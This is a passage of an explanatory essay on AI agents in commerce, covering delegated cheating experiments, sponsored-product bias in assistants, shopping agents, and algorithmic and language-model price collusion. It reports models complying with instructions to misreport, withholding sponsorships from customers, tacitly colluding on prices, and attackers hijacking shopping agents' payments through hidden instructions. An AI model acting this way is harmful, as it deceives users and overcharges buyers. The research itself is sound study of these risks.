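Someone who writes the rule "when the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit may get the same false report and still believe, and tell others, that they only asked for a good result. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. A vague goal makes it easier to cheat and still seem honest, because the machine works out how to do it. The director who asks the agent to "grow the branch" can make the same excuse.

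Köbis and colleagues mention a case from outside the laboratory, involving a tool that its makers said would help consumers write compelling reviews. When a user gave it only general guidance, it produced detailed false claims, and the authorities took action against it.

Deniability cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95% to about 75% among people who had to write every rule themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps people find it easier to have a machine make a false report than to make it themselves, even when they have to give the instruction explicitly. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiments show that people cheat more when the method of instruction is vague, but any explanation of why is still an inference.

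Operators usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which can be precise or vague. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. They judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the people who wrote rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, so some requests may have looked worse to others than to the people who wrote them. *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

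Participants asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent. The danger therefore seems to come less from delegating to a machine than from controls that let people ask for profit without saying how to get it. A pricing product with a slider from "margin" to "growth" is closer to the experiment's dial than a chat window is.

The larger difference was in how agents responded. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted the highest possible false report, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Many human agents reported honestly, even though it cost them money.

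In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that would go to the Red Cross. Here people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out between about 25% and 40% of instructions to cheat fully. The language models carried out about 60% of them in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

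A stock clerk might refuse a director's request to hide spoiled goods, and a firm that replaces the clerk with an agent may lose that check without noticing. Dishonesty could therefore increase even if nobody becomes more willing to ask for it. Köbis and colleagues also expect cheap, accessible agents to lead people to delegate more often.

### Assistants that favor a sponsor

When a firm gives its customers an AI assistant, the operator and the user have different interests. A travel site may earn a commission on some flights, while the customer wants a cheap one. The site writes the system prompt, a standing instruction that customers generally cannot see, as Hadfield and Koh point out.

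Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models as travel assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize sponsoring airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight in over half of their trials. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. A site could therefore increase its sponsored sales by switching models, without changing its prompt.

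The models seem to have been following a suggestion, with some concern for what the customer could afford, more than trying to maximize the company's commissions. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20%, recommendations changed less consistently than when they varied the customer's wealth. Models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

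In another test, the customer asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models raised the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models above to recommend a sponsored flight, yet when it mentioned one in this test, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time.

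A reproduction supports the main result but suggests that the exact percentages are fragile. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) ran the flight test on ten models with openly available weights. These models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o recommended it in 45% of trials, well below the roughly 71% that the original figures imply, perhaps because OpenAI had since updated the model. An early version of the reproduction gave a rate of only 4.7%, because the AI judge that classified the answers kept reaching its output limit before it finished writing its verdict.

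Maier and colleagues also found that users could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the open models' rate from 47% to 1% and that of two OpenAI models from 53% to zero. But in a different test, where the prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers think that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, so it would have to be addressed in the models' safety training.

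A customer will ask for a neutral table only if they suspect they need one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether people notice a sales pitch. They randomly marked a fifth of the books in a real e-book catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a book from it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

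| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

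Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Persuasion mattered far more than placement, and the reduction from labels and a warning was too small to distinguish from chance. An operator who told the chatbot to hide its purpose lost some sales but made the promotion much harder to notice.

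Whether the readers were worse off is less clear. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept their books about as often as the others. After learning which books had sponsors, only a net 5% or so of participants in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. In the flight tests, the sponsored option was clearly worse value, but there was no real customer to accept or reject it. The studies make it plausible that assistants can sell people worse products without the buyers noticing, but neither measured this directly.

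An operator can even influence a shopper's choice without changing how its assistant makes recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) examines the questions an assistant asks beforehand. Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound, a sponsor's pair is more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and hardly at all about batteries will truthfully answer "comfort." So will a shopper who cares mostly about comfort. Because the two conversations are identical, the assistant recommends the sponsor's pair to both shoppers, even though the other pair suits the first shopper better.

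Li tested this with simulated shoppers. GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and the same model then chose the product in a fresh session that did not mention the sponsor. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale changed none of the 40 choices. When the questioner was told outright to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%, which left 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off. The test is small and artificial, with six product categories built on one template. It is slightly encouraging about newer models that the mild hint had no effect, but this result concerns only the questions they ask, so it does not show that they would pass Wu and colleagues' flight test.

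### Who controls the shopper's agent

A shopper who distrusts a store's assistant could use another company's agent, which could compare several stores and ignore their promotions. The store would lose some of its power to decide what customers see, and it might respond by influencing the visiting agent or blocking it.

A store can influence an agent that it does not operate. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, AI agents bought from other agents that represented businesses. Roughly 80% to 100% of the buying agents accepted the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. In such a market, a platform that controls whose offer arrives first has great influence over what agents buy. Fake reviews and hidden instructions did not affect some models, but with others, attackers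 redirected every payment to themselves.

The order of products on a page may affect shopping agents less than it affects people. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that agents look through more listings than people do, and that a product's position affects an agent's final choice mainly when its reasoning effort is low. More reasoning usually costs more, so an agent's operator can save money by setting the effort low, which makes the shopper's purchase easier to influence through product placement.

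Amazon has tried to block a shopping agent run by Perplexity, an AI search company. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates the start of their public dispute to November 2025. A trial court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the agent from buying on Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on August 4, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes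 the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice."

Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, a request covered in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 21 Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, and had blocked Meta's Muse from its store. The appeals court had ruled only on the temporary order, so the main case remained open, and lifting an order against Perplexity does not oblige Amazon to let agents in.

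Amazon's motives are probably mixed. It has its own shopping assistant, so it gains if customers cannot use outside ones. But a store also has good reason to worry that strangers could trick an outside agent into redirecting payments. The outside agent's operator might also accept commissions from sellers, as a travel site does. Shoppers are better off with an outside agent only if its operator's interests are closer to theirs than the store's are.

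Bias in shopping agents can also affect people who never use one. Hadfield and Koh explain that if agents in a large market made random mistakes, these would roughly cancel out and prices would still reflect what people want. But when many agents favor the same marketplace or seller, their mistakes add up and prices become less informative. Bias is not always bad for buyers, though, and Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which an AI deliberately biases its recommendations so that a monopolist has to lower its price.

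### When an agent is harder to misuse than an employee

Agents could be harder to misuse than human staff because they leave records, can refuse improper orders, and have no bonus or career of their own to protect.

A director can speak to an employee privately, but instructions to an agent usually leave a record. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. This helps the owner only if someone other than the director keeps the records and they include the instructions as well as the results. Even then, an instruction as vague as "grow the branch" is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

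The result of a review also depends on what the reviewer looks for. In Li's experiment, an AI judge checked 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It found every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five of the shoppers ended up with a clearly worse product. When the judge checked whether the questions had covered the main tradeoff between the products, it failed all 20 conversations. But even with a full transcript, it could not have known which shoppers cared about sound.

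A firm can learn more by running the agent again. Wu and colleagues measured bias by putting the same kind of request to a model many times under different conditions. The wholesaler's owner could rerun the agent on last month's data, with "maximize profit" in place of "grow the branch," and compare the prices it sets, which isn't possible with a human manager and a different bonus. This advantage lasts only while the firm can run the same version of the model with the same data and settings.

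The experiments give less evidence that agents will refuse improper orders. Köbis and colleagues tried to prevent cheating by adding one of three messages, either to the system prompt or after the participant's instruction. The messages were a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, and an outright prohibition on misreporting the die roll. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating whichever message it received. In the die-roll task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came right after the participant's instruction. A person who wants to cheat will not add the prohibition, so the owner or the software's supplier would have to add it and stop the operator from removing it.

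These models came out in 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. But GPT-4 was the oldest of the four, so the newer models were not always better at refusing. A firm also can't assume that telling a model to be loyal will work. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended them over 90% of the time.

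A prohibition works best when the owner knows in advance what the misconduct will look like. A rule against misreporting stock is easy to write, but a rule against cutting prices to increase the director's bonus is much harder to apply. The agent may not know about the bonus, and an honest owner might want the same price cut to win customers or pressure a rival.

An AI agent will not take a supplier's gift or protect a branch because it has friends there. Yang and Zhai describe such agents as instruments whose work benefits their owners. Their lack of private motives is an advantage when the owner sets the agent's goal, data and measure of success, but if a director sets them, the agent can end up serving the director's private motives. A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents also loses the private motives that protect its owner. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, for example,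 some human agents gave up money rather than lie for someone else.

Whether delegating to a machine makes people more selfish depends on the setting. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people less selfish in a game where group members risk a shared loss unless they contribute enough between them. In that game, a player who gives an agent generous instructions also reduces their own risk. A director has a similar reason to protect the owner's profit if their bonus depends on profit, but not if it depends on sales.

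## What happens when people and algorithms set prices in the same market

Pricing is the best-measured case of people and machines doing the same economic work side by side. Many sellers now let software set their prices while competitors still set theirs by hand. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of the sellers of Amazon's most popular products used a pricing algorithm. Most of the algorithms researchers have tested are much simpler than language-model agents, so it is easier to see why prices rise or fall.

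A price affects the firm that charges it, its rival and its buyers, and what helps one may hurt another. Economists worry most about tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement because each expects a price cut to provoke retaliation. The owners in the olive oil example influenced a rival by changing a manager's goal, but firms can collude tacitly just by reacting to each other's last price.

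### How an algorithm learns to keep prices high

Werner studied a market in which two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Each round, both firms pick a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. They buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 4, each sells 30 units and earns 120. If one cuts its price to 3, it sells all 60 units and earns 180, and the other earns nothing. After every round there is a 95% chance of another.

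Werner trained a common type of algorithm, called Q-learning, in simulations of this market. The algorithm keeps a score for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round, which makes 216 scores in all. After each round it updates one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best score available next round)

The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old. At first the algorithm mostly tries prices at random, and later it mostly charges whichever price has the best score. Each score also reflects later rounds, so a price cut that earns 180 at once can still end up with a low score.

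Two of these algorithms, each learning only from its own profits, reached an average price of 3.97. For experiments with people, Werner picked the version that was best at making money, resisting exploitation and recovering after a price cut. That version charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise it charges 1.

Suppose a person playing against this algorithm cuts their price from 4 to 3. The algorithm charges 1 in the next round, and if the person also charges 1, it then returns to 4. The person earns 180 and then 30, or 210 in total, but would have earned 240 by staying at 4. The table shows the average result per round for three ways of playing against the algorithm. Buyers' savings are relative to a price of 4.

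| What the person does | Person earns | Algorithm's owner earns | Buyers save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 4 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Alternates between 3 and 1 | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Always charges 1 | 45 | 15 | 180 |

Repeated undercutting costs the person 15 a round and the algorithm's owner 105, and all of that money goes to the buyers.

Across all the settings Werner tried for two firms, only about a third of the Q-learning algorithms learned this rule or a variant with different prices. The experiments therefore show how people behave when they face an algorithm that is unusually good at colluding.

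### When people decide whether to delegate

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let people choose whether to use Werner's algorithm in the same two-firm market. They split 300 participants equally among three versions of the experiment. In one, people always set their own prices. In another, they could hand their pricing to the algorithm at the start of a game but could not take it back until the game ended. In the third, they could ask the algorithm for recommendations and override any of them. Everyone played five games, with newly drawn opponents for each.

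The researchers designed the experiment to give the algorithm a good chance of succeeding. Participants who could use it knew that it was designed to maximize their long-run profit, and they saw how it had performed in earlier markets. All participants also played 15 practice rounds against it.

Adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, depending on the game and the version. It averaged about 53% when the choice was binding and 82% when people could override the algorithm, and it fell with experience in both versions. Prices did not rise and fall with adoption. The table shows the average market price (the lower of the two firms' prices).

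| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Binding delegation | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Recommendations that people could override | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the last game, buyers paid the most in markets where no algorithm was available. People who set prices by hand throughout gradually learned to trust each other to keep prices high, and the algorithm seems to have interrupted that learning.

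When delegation was binding and both firms delegated, the price stayed at 4 and each firm earned 120 a round. If only one firm delegated, it earned about 57 and the person pricing by hand earned about 95. If neither did, each earned about 50. On average, then, a participant earned more by delegating, whatever the other firm did. Yet after the first game, both firms used an algorithm in only about a quarter of the markets with binding delegation.

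Undercutting explains much of the reluctance to delegate. In 44 of the 127 markets with one algorithm and one person, the person alternated between undercutting the algorithm and charging 1 to bring its price back up. Firms using the algorithm earned about 21 a round in these markets, compared with 90 in the other such markets. Someone who had earned so little by delegating had good reason to price by hand next time, even though delegating paid on average.

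The undercutters also gave up money, and they had enough practice and information to know it. Normann and colleagues conclude that the undercutters cared more about beating the other player than about earning as much as possible. In a real firm, a manager with the same preference would be giving up the owner's profit, and buyers would benefit.

When the algorithm only gave advice, prices fell because participants overrode it. In 62% to 72% of these markets, both participants chose to receive the advice, and following it would have kept the price at 4. But when the algorithm recommended 4, participants complied only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and those who didn't charged about 2.2 less on average. When it recommended 1 as punishment, between 32% and 43% charged more. This prolonged the low prices, because the algorithm recommends 4 again only after both firms have charged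 1 in the same round. In one market, that didn't happen for 21 rounds.

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, even good ones. Normann and colleagues mention earlier findings that people lose trust in an algorithm's advice after one visible error, while a similar error by a human adviser has little effect. A recommendation to charge 1 can easily look like an error to someone who has just lost a round. The option to override therefore persuaded more people to adopt the algorithm but also let them undo the benefit. When both firms used the algorithm only as advice, each earned about 69 a round, compared with 120 when both were bound by it.

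### Why one algorithm can raise prices or lower them

In Werner's own experiments, participants had no choice about who used the algorithm. The average prices, with all games combined, were as follows.

| Firms using the algorithm | Two-firm market | Three-firm market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | | 2.26 |

In two-firm markets, a single algorithm made no clear difference to prices, which jumped only when both firms had one. In three-firm markets, a single algorithm appears to have lowered prices, although the statistical evidence is weak. The algorithm returns to a price of 4 only after all three firms have charged 1 at the same time, so the two people had to coordinate with each other as well as with the algorithm, and most failed and stayed at 1.

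Normann and Sternberg (2021) found the opposite effect with a more forgiving algorithm in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*. Each of three firms chose a high or a low price. If all three chose the high price, each earned 800. If one firm undercut the other two, it earned 1,440 and they earned nothing. The algorithm chose the high price in the first round. After that, its probability of choosing the high price equaled the share of its rivals that had chosen it in the previous round, so if one of the two had undercut, the algorithm still charged the high price half the time.

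When participants did not know whether an algorithm was present, firms in markets with this algorithm chose the high price 51% of the time by the third game, compared with 22% in markets of three people. When they knew, the rates were 38% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forgiving its rivals reduced the profits of the algorithm's firm, which sold nothing whenever the algorithm charged the high price and a rival did not. All the firms earned more than in markets without an algorithm, but the algorithm's firm earned significantly less than its two rivals. Each firm would therefore prefer that a rival adopt an algorithm first, while buyers would prefer that no firm adopt one.

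Participants were bad at telling whether they had faced this algorithm. Those in all-human markets put the chance that they had faced it at 58% on average, while those who had played against it said 46%. Participants seem to have blamed machines for failed cooperation. In the binding version of the later experiment, people who faced the algorithm put the chance at 81%, probably because they had practiced against it and knew how it behaved. A manager without that practice would be bad at judging whether a competitor uses pricing software.

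The number of firms also changes how profitable undercutting is. Three firms that share a price of 4 earn 80 each. A person who undercuts two of Werner's algorithms earns 180, then 20 in the punishment round, an average of 100. Undercutting therefore earns more than cooperating in a three-firm market, but less in a two-firm one. People did not fully respond to this difference. Werner estimates that in the last game 29% of people followed the undercutting cycle in each kind of market, while 61% always cooperated with one algorithm and 48% with two.

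People get better at colluding with each other as they gain experience. In Werner's all-human markets, the average price rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third with two firms, and from 1.57 to 2.40 with three. Three algorithms averaged 2.26, well above the beginners' price but slightly below that of people playing their third game. Managers who have watched the same competitors for years are more like the experienced players, so a comparison with beginners probably exaggerates the harm that algorithms do in three-firm markets. In two-firm markets, the algorithms' prices were well above people's in all three games.

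Letting people choose whether to use an algorithm changes who ends up pricing by hand. Even in the first game of the binding version, pairs who had both declined the algorithm charged less than pairs who had never been offered one. People who refuse a colluding algorithm may be more competitive. Many also began by testing whether the other firm was using it, which is a bad way to start cooperating. An experiment that assigns algorithms at random measures their effect on an average person, but in a real market the people who still price by hand have often chosen to.

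### What one person pricing by hand can do in theory

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) prove in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that a single person can bring down prices that a group of AI agents would otherwise keep high. In their model, N sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, prices range from 0 to 1, and the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales. The agents' strategies initially form a Nash equilibrium, and then one seller stops using its agent and sets prices manually.

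The person follows a "no-regret" strategy, like the learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, and so does about as well over time as they would have with the best fixed price. This describes someone who experiments and sticks with what sells, without thinking much about how rivals will retaliate.

If the person takes over from a seller that was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to roughly

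(1 + ln N) ÷ N

of the maximum, in the worst case for buyers. That is about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The reason is that a typical seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks as the number of sellers grows. In equilibrium, a seller cannot gain by dismissing its agent, so the person's profit must be small too. But if the market price often stayed high, a no-regret seller would find a price that undercut it and would earn a good deal. Both conditions can hold only if prices are usually low.

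When M people price this way, the average price cannot exceed about M ÷ e^(M−1), whatever the agents do. This limit is 0.74 for two people and 0.09 for five.

This helps buyers, but sellers have little reason to price by hand, because a person who does so earns no more than the agent would have and may earn less. The result also gives buyers little protection in a market with two sellers, where the laboratory evidence of collusion is strongest.

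The assumptions rule out some realistic cases. If the person replaces the seller with the highest profit, the price can stay near the maximum, because the other sellers may have disciplined each other but not that seller. Real goods differ, and customers do not all move to the cheapest seller at once. Most importantly, the agents in the main result do not change their strategies after the person arrives. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can recognize the person and adapt, the price can again stay close to the maximum, however many sellers there are.

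### Petrol stations and an online shop

Data from German petrol stations support the laboratory finding that both firms in a two-firm market must use an algorithm before prices rise. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there is no public record of which ones adopted it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) identified adopters from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Adopters may differ from other stations, so the researchers also used decisions at brand headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

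An earlier working paper by Assad and the others reports that margins rose by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well, so weaker competition is the more likely cause, although the researchers could not see the algorithms.

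The petrol data fit Werner's two-firm markets almost exactly, and they do not contradict the later experiment in which the algorithm's availability lowered prices. In that experiment, the price was also 4 whenever both firms had committed to the algorithm. Both firms rarely did, because participants could change their minds between games and many enjoyed undercutting. A petrol brand's headquarters has less reason to abandon its software after one station has a bad week, and it may take less pleasure in undercutting a rival.

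Real firms also let people override pricing algorithms. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) documents this at the fashion retailer Zalando. Every week an algorithm chooses a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Managers who specialize in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger discount but not a smaller one. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers have information about fashion trends that the algorithm lacks, but they set one discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm adjusts for local demand.

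The researchers tested the overrides on around 700,000 products by secretly blocking some of them. The first trial lasted 15 days and included only overrides that a forecast ranked in the worse half for profit margins. Blocking these raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is large in percentage terms partly because many of these products were losing money under the managers' discounts, which made the baseline profit small.

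A second trial covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides for 13 days, regardless of their quality. Among products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by 14% and sales fell by 39%, with no clear change in profit overall. But profit fell when the trial blocked overrides that the forecast ranked in the better half, so those managers had known something useful.

Some overrides were valuable to Zalando and others were expensive mistakes, but both kinds gave buyers a lower price. A filter that blocks overrides with poor forecasts would raise the firm's profit partly by taking discounts away from its customers. The trials did not measure how the discounts affected rival shops, which presumably lost some sales to Zalando.

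Overrides lowered prices both at Zalando and in the laboratory, but for different reasons. Laboratory participants had no information about buyers that the algorithm lacked, so their overrides could not improve prices in the way a fashion expert's might. Zalando's rules allowed only price cuts, so the direction of an override there does not reveal a manager's motives.

### Pricing agents built on language models

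A firm can have a language model set prices without training it in a simulated market. The firm describes the job in ordinary language, and the model reads past prices and replies with a new one. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices under different instructions. In one version the researchers warned the agents not to undermine profitability, and in the other they pointed out that charging less than a competitor can increase sales. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without communicating, and seemingly harmless differences in wording like these affected how far above.

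Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a market for identical goods, where most older learning algorithms end up charging little more than cost. Agents that read the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they played each other. Agents that read only a summary of their own past results and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices. The second arrangement uses the model less often, so a firm might choose it to save money and unintentionally give its customers lower prices.

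Newer models may also be better than people at designing pricing rules that keep prices high. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people and language models chose from the same set of rules. The model Llama's designs led to lower prices than people's did, but those of more advanced models led to significantly higher prices. Prices were highest with the rules GLM-5 designed with its reasoning switched on.

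Rival firms often buy their software from different suppliers, so in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from four companies into markets with four sellers. Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive profit and monopoly profit the sellers captured. When all four used the same model, Claude agents captured 79%, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, which left both sellers and buyers worse off. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might rank differently.

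Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than markets in which the same models each competed only against copies of themselves, because Gemini opened with the highest price and held it. The other firms charged a few cents less and took the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek earned the most in these mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, though how the firms split the money made no difference to buyers. Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, much like the firm with the forgiving algorithm in Normann and Sternberg's experiment.

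*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern between a large model that holds the high price and a small one that follows. In that study, a plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices. But Lee cites an experiment in which agents competed on quantity and prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, so firms and regulators cannot yet rely on such instructions.

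Neither Lee nor Bichler and colleagues had people set prices against the agents, but one of Bichler and colleagues' tests hints at what might happen. They matched language-model agents with a simple program that keeps undercutting its rival's price. The agents soon learned to set a very high price for the program to undercut, which kept both sellers' prices well above cost. A person who always prices slightly below the competition could fall into the same pattern. That person would sell plenty and the agent's owner would still make money, but buyers would lose the protection that a stubborn human competitor gives them against simpler algorithms.

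## How agents change their conduct when another process does better

An agent does not always react when a competitor does better. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agent kept its price high while cheaper rivals took its customers. Even when an agent does not react, its conduct may change, sometimes because a person changes it.

Suppose the northern branch has a better year than the southern one. If the southern branch's agent can read both branches' accounts, it might cut its prices to catch up. The company that supplies the agent might train a new version on sales messages that won orders. The operations director might replace the agent's instructions with those of a more profitable agent. Or the agent might stop waiting for slow colleagues and send its orders to a supplier's software.

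Only an agent that tries to catch up needs to know how its rival is doing. Training and copying can change an agent that knows nothing about any rival, and an agent that bypasses slow people only needs to know how long they take. The owner could stop the southern agent from trying to catch up with the northern branch by hiding that branch's accounts, but this would not prevent the other changes.

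### The reward for getting ahead

An agent has a relative performance incentive if its reward depends on how it does compared with a rival. A firm can create one by accident, for instance by promising next year's budget to whichever branch earns more. In the purest case, the agent maximizes its own firm's profit minus the rival's.

In the olive oil market, the price is 100 minus the total sold, each unit costs 40, and two profit-maximizing firms earn 400 each. If the agent's firm sells a units and its rival sells b,

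lead = (a − b) × (60 − a − b) = (60a − a²) − (60b − b²)

The agent controls only the first bracket, which is largest when a is 30, so it sells 30 units whatever the rival does. A human manager who maximizes profit responds by cutting back to 15.

| Goals | Output | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 | 800 |
| Agent maximizes its lead, manager maximizes profit | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 | about 1,013 |
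| Agent maximizes its lead, manager keeps selling 20 | 30 and 20 | 50 | 300 and 200 | 1,250 |
| Both maximize their lead | 30 and 30 | 40 | 0 and 0 | 1,800 |

An agent runs one firm and earns 450, while a manager runs a rival firm and earns 225. If the rival's owner tries to match the higher profit by replacing the manager with the same agent, the price falls to cost and the rival's profit drops to zero. The owner could recover the 225 by returning to the manager's output of 15 units, but the other firm would then earn 450 again, so an owner who judges the business by its ranking will not make that change.

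An agent's firm can also be ahead of its rival and still earn less than it did before. If the manager keeps selling 20 units, the agent's firm earns 300, which is more than its rival earns but 100 less than before. The same thing happens in the earlier example of differentiated products, where each firm sets a price. Both firms used to charge 60 and earn 800. An agent that maximizes its lead charges 55, and a profit-maximizing rival responds with 58.75. The agent's firm then earns about 731 and the rival about 703. Strategic delegation raised prices in that market, but maximizing the lead lowers prices in both markets.

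Firms can reach the competitive outcome even if none of them is trying to earn more than its rivals. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved this in 1997 for identical firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most and occasionally try a different output at random. In the long run, they almost always sell the competitive quantity, at which the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

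In the olive oil market, a firm that raises its sales from 20 units to 25 while its rival still sells 20 earns 375 instead of 400, but the rival's profit falls further, to 300. The rival copies the change, and both earn 250. The firms keep raising their sales this way until each sells 30. If one firm then tries 25, it earns 125 but its rival earns 150, so the rival has no reason to copy it. Werner's pricing algorithms, by contrast, learned only from their own profits, and two of them together settled on a high price. Prices can therefore depend on whether a firm learns from its own results or from its rival's.

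Buyers benefit when firms compete on price or output. When both olive oil firms try to get ahead of each other, buyers gain 1,000 and the owners lose 800. But buyers are worse off when firms compete by making false promises. Suppose two wholesalers each supply 50 restaurants, and one firm's agent wins ten of the other's customers by promising delivery times it cannot meet. The other firm's agent then makes the same promise and wins them back. Neither firm has gained anything, and all 100 restaurants now get late deliveries.

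### When operators copy the winner

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied copying among agents that could not have noticed a rival. In each run, 20 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 25 arithmetic problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

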